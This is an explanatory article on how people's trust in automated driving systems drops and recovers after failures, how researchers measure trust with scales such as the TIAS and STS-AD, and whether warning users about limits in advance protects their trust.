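# How people regain trust in an AI system after it fails, and what showing them its failures does

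## Trust, failure and counterfactual failure examples

Trust in automation is a field of research on how much people rely on machines that act for them, and whether that reliance matches what the machines can do. Many of its early cases came from aircraft, ships and factories. The field now includes many kinds of AI systems, such as partly self-driving cars, and much of the research is about what happens to trust after a machine makes a mistake.

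A car brakes reliably for pedestrians but misses some of them when the sun is low. Its owner has just seen it miss one, and braked in time herself. Now she has to decide whether to leave the system on for the rest of the drive home, and whether to use it tomorrow at noon, when it works well. The manufacturer has to decide whether to show her other situations in which the car would miss someone, so that she knows when to watch more closely. More examples of failure might put her off a system that is nearly always right, so the manufacturer could instead let her rebuild her confidence over many uneventful drives.

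The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. According to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that lists nine crashes. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

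### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. This is the field's most common definition. Under it, a person needs to trust a car only if the car could fail and the failure could leave them worse off.

Reliance is whether the person then leaves the system in control or takes over. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an observer cannot infer one directly from the other. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes too long or requires more effort than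 it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also change reliance without changing trust.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, also much cited, instead treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. The owner's attitude toward her car could be the same on an empty road and outside a school, but she would still have good reason to keep her foot over the brake outside the school. An experimenter who measured trust only by how often she braked would record a loss of trust that had not occurred.

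Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. They also describe specificity, which matters a great deal in the low-sun case. Trust is specific if it varies with the system's separate functions and changing circumstances, and unspecific if it is one general judgment of the whole system.

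Some made-up figures show why one overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose the car brakes for 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in ordinary light and for 900 of every 1,000 in low sun, and that one crossing in twenty happens in low sun. Over 1,000 crossings, it will miss about one pedestrian in the 950 ordinary ones and five in the 50 with low sun, or about six in all. An owner whose trust matches that average, about 99.4%, appears well calibrated, but she expects six misses per 1,000 in any light. The car misses 100 per 1,000 in low sun, so she badly overtrusts it there, and one per 1,000 in ordinary light, so she slightly undertrusts it then. She needs two levels of trust and a way to tell from the driver's seat which one applies.

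A single miss at dusk will not give her that. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The miss gives her only a little performance information. If she also learns that the car relies on cameras alone and that glare washes out their picture, she has process information and can infer that a bright reflection off a wet road may be just as bad. Trust based on several of these kinds of information also tends to be steadier than trust based on one.

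### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite errors in using automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, where people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

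For the owner, misuse would be reading her phone while the sun is shining into the car's cameras. Disuse would be switching the system off for good and then, when tired, failing to notice a pedestrian for whom the car would have braked. The harm from disuse is much harder to count because, while a regulator can have a record of a crash that follows from misuse, nobody reports that a switched-off system would have saved a pedestrian.

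Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is. The same problem could arise with automatic braking for pedestrians. If an engineer made the car brake for fainter shapes in glare, it would miss fewer people. But if most faint shapes in glare are not people, the car would also brake for shadows, and some owners would turn the braking off.

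They also use the term "abuse" for when designers automate a function without due regard for what that leaves the human to do. Asking a driver to sit idle through hundreds of good stops and then catch the one the car misses is arguably abuse. If so, the owner's trust is not the only thing at fault in the low-sun case.

### Planned limits, malfunctions and the low-sun miss

The level of automation determines who is responsible for catching a miss. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an international association of engineers, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the feature in use at the time, so one car can offer features at several levels. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking that only activates for a moment. The owner's car is best thought of as having a Level 2 feature that brakes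 for pedestrians as part of its ongoing driving.

SAE and the International Organization for Standardization also issued the standard jointly, as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. It divides the work as follows at the three levels that matter most for trust:

- At Level 2 (partial automation) the feature steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises it and does everything else. In low sun, spotting the pedestrian is still her job.
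- At Level 3 (conditional automation) the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the user need not supervise it. She must be ready to take over when it asks her to.
- At Level 4 (high automation) the system also handles its own breakdowns and limits, for instance by pulling over and parking. Nobody inside has to take over, and in a car without controls nobody could.

Engineers call the set conditions the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the example of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The edge of that domain is a planned limit. When a Level 3 car reaches it, the car issues a take-over request to notify the driver that they should promptly begin or resume driving. SAE's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, calls this a "request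 to intervene". The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

A malfunction means that a part has broken, such as a camera or a radar unit. At Level 3, both a malfunction and a planned limit can trigger a take-over request, so the driver cannot tell from the request alone which has happened. If the car has reached a planned limit and alerted her, the system has worked as designed, and she has no reason to trust it less in other situations. If a sensor has broken, she has reason to doubt every function that uses it until somebody repairs it.

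The low-sun miss fits neither description, because nothing broke and the driver received no request. *Taxonomy and definitions* does not count a passing lapse by a Level 1 or 2 feature as a system failure if it comes from inherent design limitations and the feature otherwise keeps doing its part. By that definition the owner's car did not fail, but this is unlikely to reassure her. For trust, a failure is any case in which the system gets it wrong, and silent failures are the most dangerous because they give the driver no cue to act.

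The regulator's main worry about the Tesla crashes is also that drivers got no timely warning. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. Tesla began work in June 2024 on an update to the software that detects degraded vision. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. An owner who is told only that her car has been updated learns very little about whether she can now rely on it at dusk.

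### Five ways to learn about a failure

The owner could find out about low sun in at least five ways, and discussions of "showing people failures" tend not to distinguish between them.

| What reaches the owner | The low-sun version | Did this miss happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A failure she lives through | The car does not slow at dusk, and she brakes | Yes, in front of her |
| A replay of a real failure | A recording of that miss, or of one in another car | Yes |
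| A counterfactual failure example | A simulation of a crossing that the car handled at noon, with the sun lowered until the car misses the pedestrian | No |
| A limitation disclosure in words | "The system may not detect pedestrians in direct glare" | It describes no particular miss |
| A counterfactual explanation | "If the sun had been higher, the car would have braked" | Yes, here, though such a statement can also concern a success |

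Replays and counterfactual failure examples are both failure examples, meaning cases shown to a user in which the system fails. Someone has to choose these examples, whereas an owner sees failures in ordinary driving at the rate the car produces them. A year of driving therefore teaches her something about how often the car fails. Ten failure examples in a row can't teach her this, because they could come from a car that misses one pedestrian in ten or one in a million.

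A counterfactual failure example can isolate the cause of a failure well. It keeps the street, the speed and the pedestrian's coat the same and changes only the position of the sun, whereas a replay of a failure at dusk leaves the user to guess which of these factors caused it. However, the user has to believe the simulation, and a simulated failure to detect the pedestrian is only as reliable as the simulator's model of how real cameras behave in glare.

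Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual failure examples are easy to confuse because both involve a change to the situation, but they usually run in opposite directions. A counterfactual failure example starts from a success and alters the scene until the car fails. A counterfactual explanation starts from whatever the car did and states what would have changed it, so after a failure it describes what would have led to success. It can also explain good driving, as in "the car slowed because of the cyclist, and would otherwise have kept its speed." *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that gives at least part of the reason for an outcome, in a form its audience can understand. A replay alone does not meet this definition, but a counterfactual failure example in which the viewer watches the sun go down comes close.

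### One example, two owners

Suppose the manufacturer sends the same accurate counterfactual failure example to two owners who have each seen one miss. The first put it down to bad luck and still answers messages at dusk. He overtrusts the car in low sun, and the example may get him to look up. The second turned the system off that evening and has not used it since. She already trusts the car far too little at noon, and another miss, even a simulated one, deepens that undertrust and gives her one more reason to leave the system off.

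An owner may trust the car too much at dusk and too little at noon. An example of the car failing in low sun can correct her trust at dusk, but if she takes it as evidence about the car in general, it can also lower her trust at noon even further. No known study has both shown people counterfactual failure examples and tracked how their trust recovers after a failure, so the evidence comes from experiments that test one or the other.

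Researchers and designers have three broad approaches to the effect of failures on trust. One is to show failures in advance, so that the owner of a car with automatic braking, for example, knows where it is weak before a miss surprises her. Another is to let good performance restore trust, since her confidence can recover as the car continues to brake properly, and showing her more failures may only keep it low. The third is to repair trust deliberately, with an apology, an explanation, a promise or an announced fix.

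## How trust in automation is measured

Each of these approaches predicts that trust will rise or fall at some point, so testing any of them requires measuring trust before the failure, just after it and at least once more later. Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so most researchers ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The main alternative is to record what people do, such as how often a driver takes over.

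### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS). People respond to twelve statements about a system, each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian, Bisantz and colleagues derived the statements from people's judgments about words, whereas earlier questionnaires had relied on their designers' theories of trust. They published the work in 1998 as *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, and a journal version followed in 2000.

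Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words had to do with trust and described trust in their own words, which led to a list of 96 words. Then 120 people rated how closely each word relates to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 words with the strongest ratings. Only ten of these people were thinking about trust in automated systems, while the rest were thinking about trust between people or trust in general.

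Jian and colleagues grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "deception", "lie", "betray" and "phony" were in the group for "The system is deceptive". The group for "The system is reliable" also included "love" and "friendship", words few people would use to describe a car.

The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust. People had tied the words closest to trust least closely to distrust, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. The usual scoring, which Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) describe in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, follows from that. The researcher subtracts each answer to a distrust statement from 8, so that strong agreement counts as low trust, and then adds up or averages all twelve. Suppose the owner from the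 low-sun example fills in the scale the day after the miss:

| Statement | Her answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | 4 | 4 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 5 | 3 |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 4 | 4 |
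| 6. I am confident in the system | 4 | 4 |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. The system has integrity | 5 | 5 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 4 | 4 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 4 | 4 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 4 | 4 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 6 | 6 |

The right-hand column adds up to 55, an average of 4.6. Some of that score comes from statements that have little to do with the miss. Statement 2 adds a 7 because hardly anyone thinks a car is underhanded for failing to see a pedestrian. Her 6 for familiarity also raises the score, although she may have given it because she now knows how the car fails. Wright and colleagues found that the familiarity statement fitted the rest of the scale weakly and suggested rewording it or testing the scale without it.

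None of the people who helped to derive the scale rated a machine they had used, and Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still had to be validated. In George Mason University's database of scales, the development of the TIAS scores six of thirteen points (46%) on an expert checklist, partly because the original article reported no test of reliability or validity. The reviewers also noted that the article did not explain how the words became statements.

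### Do trust and distrust need separate scores?

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) write in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that researchers had by then used the TIAS unaltered in at least 100 reports. They tested the scale and found that it skews towards positive ratings. The owner's 4.6 is above the midpoint of 4, but this skew makes it poor evidence that she trusts the car more than she distrusts it. The skew matters less when a researcher compares the same person's ratings before and after a failure, as long as it affects both equally. But if it pushes the first rating close to 7, the scale has little room to record a later rise.

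Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the twelve answers reflect one attitude. They analysed answers from 1,485 people in the US. Each person watched two short videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and poorly in the other. In the videos of poor performance, the car approached a crosswalk and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as whether 50 is bigger than 5,000.

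They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying attitudes, or factors, that could explain why certain answers rise and fall together. A model with a single factor fitted the answers poorly, scoring 0.887 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is acceptable. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952, but even this model missed the usual target on another index. Two factors had also fitted better than one in a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues with 60 students, and in the analysis by Wright and colleagues of 503 questionnaires from people who had worked with automated vehicles in simulations.

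In the answers that Scharowski and colleagues collected, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would make them exact opposites. Jian and colleagues had found −0.95, but they calculated it from average ratings of words. Their figure shows that words for trust and words for distrust have opposite meanings, though one person could still feel some of both about the same car.

The strongest objection to treating trust and distrust as two factors is that the separation may come from the wording. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports the distinction, since distrust is associated with fear and suspicion and is more than a lack of confidence. In their data, negative emotions were more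 closely associated with distrust than with low trust. An experiment by Wright and colleagues gives another reason to separate the two. Twenty people worked with target-recognition software under four conditions. Those who thought the software made more errors trusted it less in all four conditions, but clearly distrusted it more in only one.

If the factors are separate, a failure could raise distrust without lowering trust by the same amount. After the miss, the owner might become wary of the car and still call it dependable. A response to the failure could then improve only one of the two. If she felt misled about what the car could do, a frank apology might make her less suspicious without making the car seem more reliable, and a software update might do the reverse.

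So far there is little direct evidence of this for cars. Scharowski and colleagues found average trust of 4.1 in the safe car and 2.1 in the one that seemed not to slow down, while distrust was 2.9 and 5.0, so both scores differed by about two points. An obvious failure may change both at once, and participants in that experiment never saw the car recover. Still, reporting two scores loses no information, because anyone can calculate the combined score from them. For the owner in the table, the two scores would be 4.4 for trust and 3.2 for distrust.

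McGrath and colleagues (2025) viewed the single score more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first two studies, 540 people read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that was either good or bad at its job, or either fair or unfair to its users. TIAS scores differed greatly between the good and bad versions, by about 1.6 standard deviations for the self-driving car in both studies. The scores also predicted whether people intended to use the application. Like Scharowski and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found two factors, but they judged the twelve answers consistent enough to average, whereas Scharowski and colleagues advise strongly against an overall score. Both teams tested people who had only read about an AI or watched one on video, so neither shows how the scale performs with drivers who have come to rely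 on a car and then seen it fail.

### Short scales and repeated questions

Researchers who give a questionnaire only at the end of an experiment can't distinguish a driver whose trust stayed the same from one whose trust collapsed and recovered. They could measure trust repeatedly, but twelve statements are a lot to answer after every crossing. McGrath and colleagues point out that such a long scale interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it, which is why researchers usually give it at the end of a task.

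They therefore selected three of the twelve statements, numbers 6, 10 and 11 in the table above, which are about confidence, reliability and being able to trust the system. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, this short form separated good from bad assistants and predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale. However, all three statements come from the trust half of the TIAS, so if a failure leaves a driver suspicious after her confidence has returned, her score on the short form will still show a full recovery.

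The TIAS and its short form also measure trust in the car as a whole, although the owner may trust it at noon and not at dusk. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, describes a six-statement scale for one driving situation at a time. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) lists the statements and used the scale right after each of six driving videos. People rate from 1 to 7 whether they trusted the automation in that situation and whether they would have driven better themselves. They also rate whether the car drove well enough for them to do something else, how risky the situation was, and whether the car made a safe judgment and reacted appropriately.

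Holthausen's first validation study found that people gave different ratings after a video of a near failure than after videos without one, and that situational trust could be separated from general trust in automation. Scharowski and colleagues had people rate the same car videos on both kinds of scale. On the STS-AD, the situational scale, the safe car averaged 4.6 and the car that seemed not to slow down averaged 1.5. That gap was about three points, compared with two on the trust half of the TIAS, the general scale. Similarly, in an experiment with images of skin lesions, a general trust scale was less sensitive than ratings of individual cases.

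A larger gap on the STS-AD may partly reflect perceived risk rather than trust in the car, because one of its statements is about how risky the situation is. A passenger in heavy snow might agree that the situation was risky even if the car drove perfectly. Researchers comparing dusk with noon should therefore analyze the answers about the car separately from the one about risk.

Short repeated measures are best for finding out when trust changes and in which situations. In *The more you know*, for example, Kraus et al. (2019) measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive. The full TIAS is better for measuring distrust and people's overall judgment of a system. Researchers can combine the two approaches. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people answered a few questions, including two adapted from the STS-AD, after each driving scenario, and a separate set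 of trust questions before and after the whole task.

### What people do

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort trust measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones. Physiological measures include skin conductance and brain activity, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) notes that they usually require special hardware. Behaviour is easier to record. In a car, researchers can count how often the driver takes over or looks up from another task to check on the driving. With a system that gives advice, they can count how often people accept the advice or change their own answer to match it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) adds how long people take to decide and how willing they are to delegate a decision.

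In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) found that trust ratings and behaviour diverged. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car in situations where a driver might need to take over. In the ten opening videos, the car either always succeeded, to create overtrust, or always failed, to create undertrust. Each student then watched 20 more videos in which the car failed once, four times or six times, for an accuracy of 95%, 80% or 70%. They did this in three sessions, one for each accuracy level.

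The failure videos were altered versions of scenes that the car could handle. In one video, for example, the car changes lanes to avoid a broken-down truck. In the altered version, there is fog, and the car does not detect the truck and crashes into it. One would make a counterfactual failure example the same way. The experiment was about accuracy and first impressions, so it did not test whether people learn anything from comparing the two versions.

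Each video paused for nine seconds before the car acted, and the students said whether they would like to take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did. They also completed the STS-AD 21 times per session, once after the first ten videos and then after each of the other 20. This took 126 answers, while the full TIAS would have required 252.

The students' ratings soon matched the car's accuracy, however the car had performed at first, but their choices still depended on that early performance. Students who had first seen ten successes agreed with the car more often, and those who had first seen ten failures changed their minds less often after seeing what it did. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that early failures affect trust only briefly.

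The agreement score depends partly on the car's accuracy. A student "agreed" with the car if she left it in control and it succeeded, or if she wanted to take over and it failed. Someone who never asks to take over therefore scores 95% with the most accurate car and 70% with the least accurate one, even though she behaves the same way with both. Comparing the two openings is fairer because both groups then watched equally accurate cars. But the students were giving yes-or-no answers about a video, and it is easier to leave a car in control when a crash can't hurt anyone.

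Other experiments have produced mixed results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship between self-reported trust and behaviour, and others in which the two differed considerably. In one of these, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers called the mismatch a "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely.

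Part of the explanation is that reliance also depends on workload and risk, as Lee and See argued. Another part is that reliance is often a yes-or-no decision, while trust comes in degrees. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system even though one considers it far more trustworthy than the other does. The owner might leave the car in control at dusk because she trusts it again, or because she is exhausted. She also rates the car after the drive, when she has time to think, but has only a second or two to decide whether to brake.

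Trust ratings and measures of behaviour can't replace each other. Ratings are better evidence of a person's attitude, but behaviour matters more for safety. A driver who says she is wary of the car but doesn't watch the road is no safer than one who trusts it completely.

### Recovery share and calibration error

To compare recoveries, it helps to express each one as a share of the trust that the failure cost:

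recovery share = (later trust − trust after failure) ÷ (trust before − trust after failure)

If the owner's rating was 5.6 before the miss, 4.2 just after it and 5.1 a month later, she lost 1.4 points and regained 0.9. Her recovery share is 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 64%. A share of 0% means she has regained none of the trust she lost, and a share above 100% means she trusts the car more than she did before the miss.

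The share of lost trust that people regain is unreliable when the drop is small. If trust fell by only 0.2 points, a chance difference of 0.1 in the later rating changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share also depends on when the researcher asks, so a result measured after ten minutes is not comparable with one measured after a month. It also doesn't explain why trust came back. To attribute the recovery to an apology, for example, a study also needs a group that experienced the same failure and received no apology.

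The same formula works for distrust, and applying it separately can reveal a difference that a combined score hides. Suppose a failure lowers a driver's average on the seven trust statements from 5.6 to 5.0 and raises her average on the five distrust statements from 1.8 to 4.2. After a repair, the averages are 5.5 and 3.6. She has regained 83% of the trust she lost, but only 25% of the increase in her distrust has been reversed. The usual combined score gives a recovery share of 40%.

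Recovery share compares trust with its level before the failure, which may have been wrong. Calibration error is the gap between a user's estimate of a system's reliability and its actual reliability. Researchers can't calculate it from a TIAS rating, because no particular rating corresponds to 90% reliability. They have to ask users for an estimate in the same units as the actual reliability, with a question such as "Out of 100 pedestrians in low sun, for how many would the car brake?"

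The owner's car brakes for 90 out of 100 pedestrians in low sun. Suppose she estimated 99 before the miss and 80 just after. The table gives two possible outcomes a month later, using her estimate in place of a trust rating in the recovery formula.

| | Her estimate | Calibration error | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | 99% | +9 points | |
| Just after the miss | 80% | −10 points | 0% |
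| A month later, full recovery | 99% | +9 points | 100% |
| A month later, partial recovery | 90% | 0 | 53% |

After full recovery, she again expects the car to miss one pedestrian in 100, when it misses ten in 100. Partial recovery leaves her with the correct estimate. A study that reports only how much of the lost trust returned would wrongly rank full recovery higher.

The sign of a calibration error is worth keeping because it shows whether the user overestimates the system (positive) or underestimates it (negative). Averaging can hide both kinds of error. If one owner's estimate is 9 points too high and another's is 9 points too low, their average error is zero although neither is well calibrated. Asking for a single estimate across all lighting conditions can likewise hide overestimates in some conditions and underestimates in others. Calibration error supplements a trust rating but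 does not replace it, because someone who believes a car is 90% reliable may still feel uneasy in it.

In an experiment, the researcher sets how often the system fails and so knows its actual reliability. A car owner has only her own drives to judge by, which may be too few to estimate it well. A system that is 95% reliable will fail exactly once in 20 attempts about 38% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable about 27% of the time. Someone who has seen one failure in 20 attempts therefore has little basis for telling which of the two she is using, even though one fails twice as often as the other.

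## The case for showing users failures in advance

A car's manufacturer may have tested it at thousands of crossings in every kind of light, and so may know about weaknesses that an owner hasn't yet encountered. If those tests show that low sun causes the car to miss pedestrians, the manufacturer can tell the owner before her first drive, or show her examples. One reason to do this is safety, because she will know when to watch the road more closely. Another is the prediction that she will lose less trust when the car does fail to detect someone, because she knew it could happen.

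### Why an expected failure should cost less trust

The prediction assumes that trust depends on expectations. A user has more reason to reconsider the system after a failure that contradicts her expectations than after one she expected, which gives her little new information. In an illustration with invented figures, the car from the low-sun example misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary light and 100 in 1,000 in low sun.

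Suppose nobody has told the owner about low sun. She is 90% sure that the car misses one pedestrian in 1,000 whatever the light. She leaves a 10% chance that it is a bad car, which misses 100 in 1,000 whatever the light. On average she expects about 11 misses in 1,000. Then the car misses somebody at the very first crossing. A bad car is 100 times as likely to do this as a good one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that she has a bad car is now:

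(0.10 × 0.100) ÷ (0.10 × 0.100 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.92

She now expects about 92 misses in 1,000. That is nearly right for dusk but far too high for noon, when the car misses only one in 1,000. An owner who knew from the start that the car misses more often in low sun would have expected 100 misses in 1,000 at dusk and one at noon, and she would have no reason to change either estimate after a miss at dusk.

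The uninformed owner's reaction was reasonable given what she knew. She couldn't tell that the miss had to do with the light, so she trusted the car less in all conditions. If advance information works as this argument predicts, it lowers an owner's trust at dusk before anyone is in danger and protects her trust at noon after a miss.

Real users may begin with higher expectations than this owner. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aids during the task. A "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines work almost flawlessly, could explain this mismatch. One machine error is enough to contradict the schema, whereas one human error changes little because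 most people expect others to make occasional mistakes.

The schema may be weaker for cars. In the two driving experiments described next, people who had not yet tried the car rated their trust in it at 4.6 and 4.9 out of 7 on average, lower than one would expect if they believed it was flawless. But the argument doesn't depend on the schema, only on users expecting fewer failures, or different ones, than they later encounter.

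### Two simulated drives with a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues tested the argument in *The more you know* (2019). In their first experiment, 31 people with an average age of 24 went for a 23-mile drive on a simulated motorway in a Level 3 car, which overtook other vehicles by itself. While it drove, they played Tetris on a tablet. There was a prize for a high score, but they would lose all their points if they had an accident or committed a traffic violation. They rated their trust 12 times on a shortened German version of the TIAS, mostly in pauses after the car had overtaken another vehicle.

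Everyone received a take-over request early in the drive. Average trust across the sample fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the request and was back at 5.52 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. Later, 16 of the 31 people experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a visual and an audible alert, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. This failure was much milder than the low-sun miss because the car detected the problem, alerted the driver and stopped safely.

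The second experiment had 47 participants and no take-over requests. Kraus and colleagues told about half the participants that reflections and glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These informed drivers also learned in detail how the stop worked and experienced one during practice. The uninformed drivers knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. About half of each group then experienced a malfunction in the main drive.

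| Group | Just before the malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre | End of main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Experiment 2, uninformed, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Experiment 2, informed, malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Experiment 2, uninformed, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
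| Experiment 2, informed, no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

(Groups without a malfunction gave their ratings at the same points in the drive.)

In the first experiment, drivers lost 0.63 points of trust after the malfunction and had regained 108% of that loss one manoeuvre later. In the second experiment, uninformed drivers lost 0.47 points and regained 89% of that just as quickly. Informed drivers lost only 0.08 points after the malfunction. Informed drivers who had no malfunction lost 0.12 points, so the smaller drop may just be noise. Kraus and colleagues suspect that a longer questionnaire at that point in the drive made some people more critical.

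Warning people about glare also didn't noticeably lower their trust before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 among drivers who had been warned and 5.33 among those who hadn't, a difference well within the range expected by chance. This might reassure a manufacturer that worries about scaring off customers, although an experiment with 47 people could easily miss a small drop in trust.

The main result is less certain than it looks in the table. Kraus and colleagues tested each group separately and found a statistically significant dip and recovery in trust among the 11 uninformed drivers who had a malfunction, but not among the 12 informed drivers who had one. A significant result in one small group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, which the researchers would have had to test by comparing the two dips directly.

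The researchers did check whether the information had changed people's expectations. Drivers who experienced the malfunction answered three questions about how much they had expected one. The informed drivers averaged 3.8 out of 7, against 2.4 for the uninformed. The information therefore seems to have raised expectations of a malfunction, as the case for advance warning assumes, but even the informed drivers scored just below the midpoint of the scale. If their trust really did hold up better, a moderate change in expectations was enough.

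Which part of the preparation helped is less clear. Drivers in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction and an emergency stop during practice, but nobody had explained the cause, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points. Experiencing a failure in practice without learning its cause may therefore do little to protect trust. This comparison is weak evidence at most, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

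One result from the first experiment does not fit the argument well. Everyone received another take-over request after the main drive, and trust fell by 0.70 points among drivers who had not had a malfunction and by 0.49 among those who had. It was still falling at the final rating. The request should have surprised drivers less, because they had already dealt with one in practice and one on the road. Perhaps they expected requests, but not so many. However, only one manoeuvre followed, and trust might have recovered over a longer drive.

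Informed and uninformed drivers ended the second experiment with almost the same trust, so advance information can only have spared the informed drivers a temporary dip. For the owner in the low-sun example, that dip comes just when she has to decide whether to leave the system on for the drive home. Kraus and colleagues measured attitudes, not behaviour, so it is unclear whether a half-point dip would have changed her decision.

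### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

We can learn little from a single malfunction on one drive about limits that drivers meet repeatedly. Beggiato and Krems studied such limits in an experiment published in 2013. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes the experiment. They used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

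Beggiato and Krems divided 51 drivers into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same system. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out problems that drivers would meet, and one was too critical and included additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then used the system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

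Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct description. It also grew among those who had read the overcritical one, though from a lower starting point. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell steadily over the three drives and did not recover. All three groups drove with the same system on the same road, so the difference must come from what they had read. This is the best evidence for telling users about failures in advance, because the drivers who knew what to expect gained trust even while the system was failing.

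Beggiato and Krems also recorded how often drivers completed a visual side task, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will leave the task alone and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. The correct description therefore produced higher trust in general and closer attention where the system was weak, a combination Lee and See would call specific trust.

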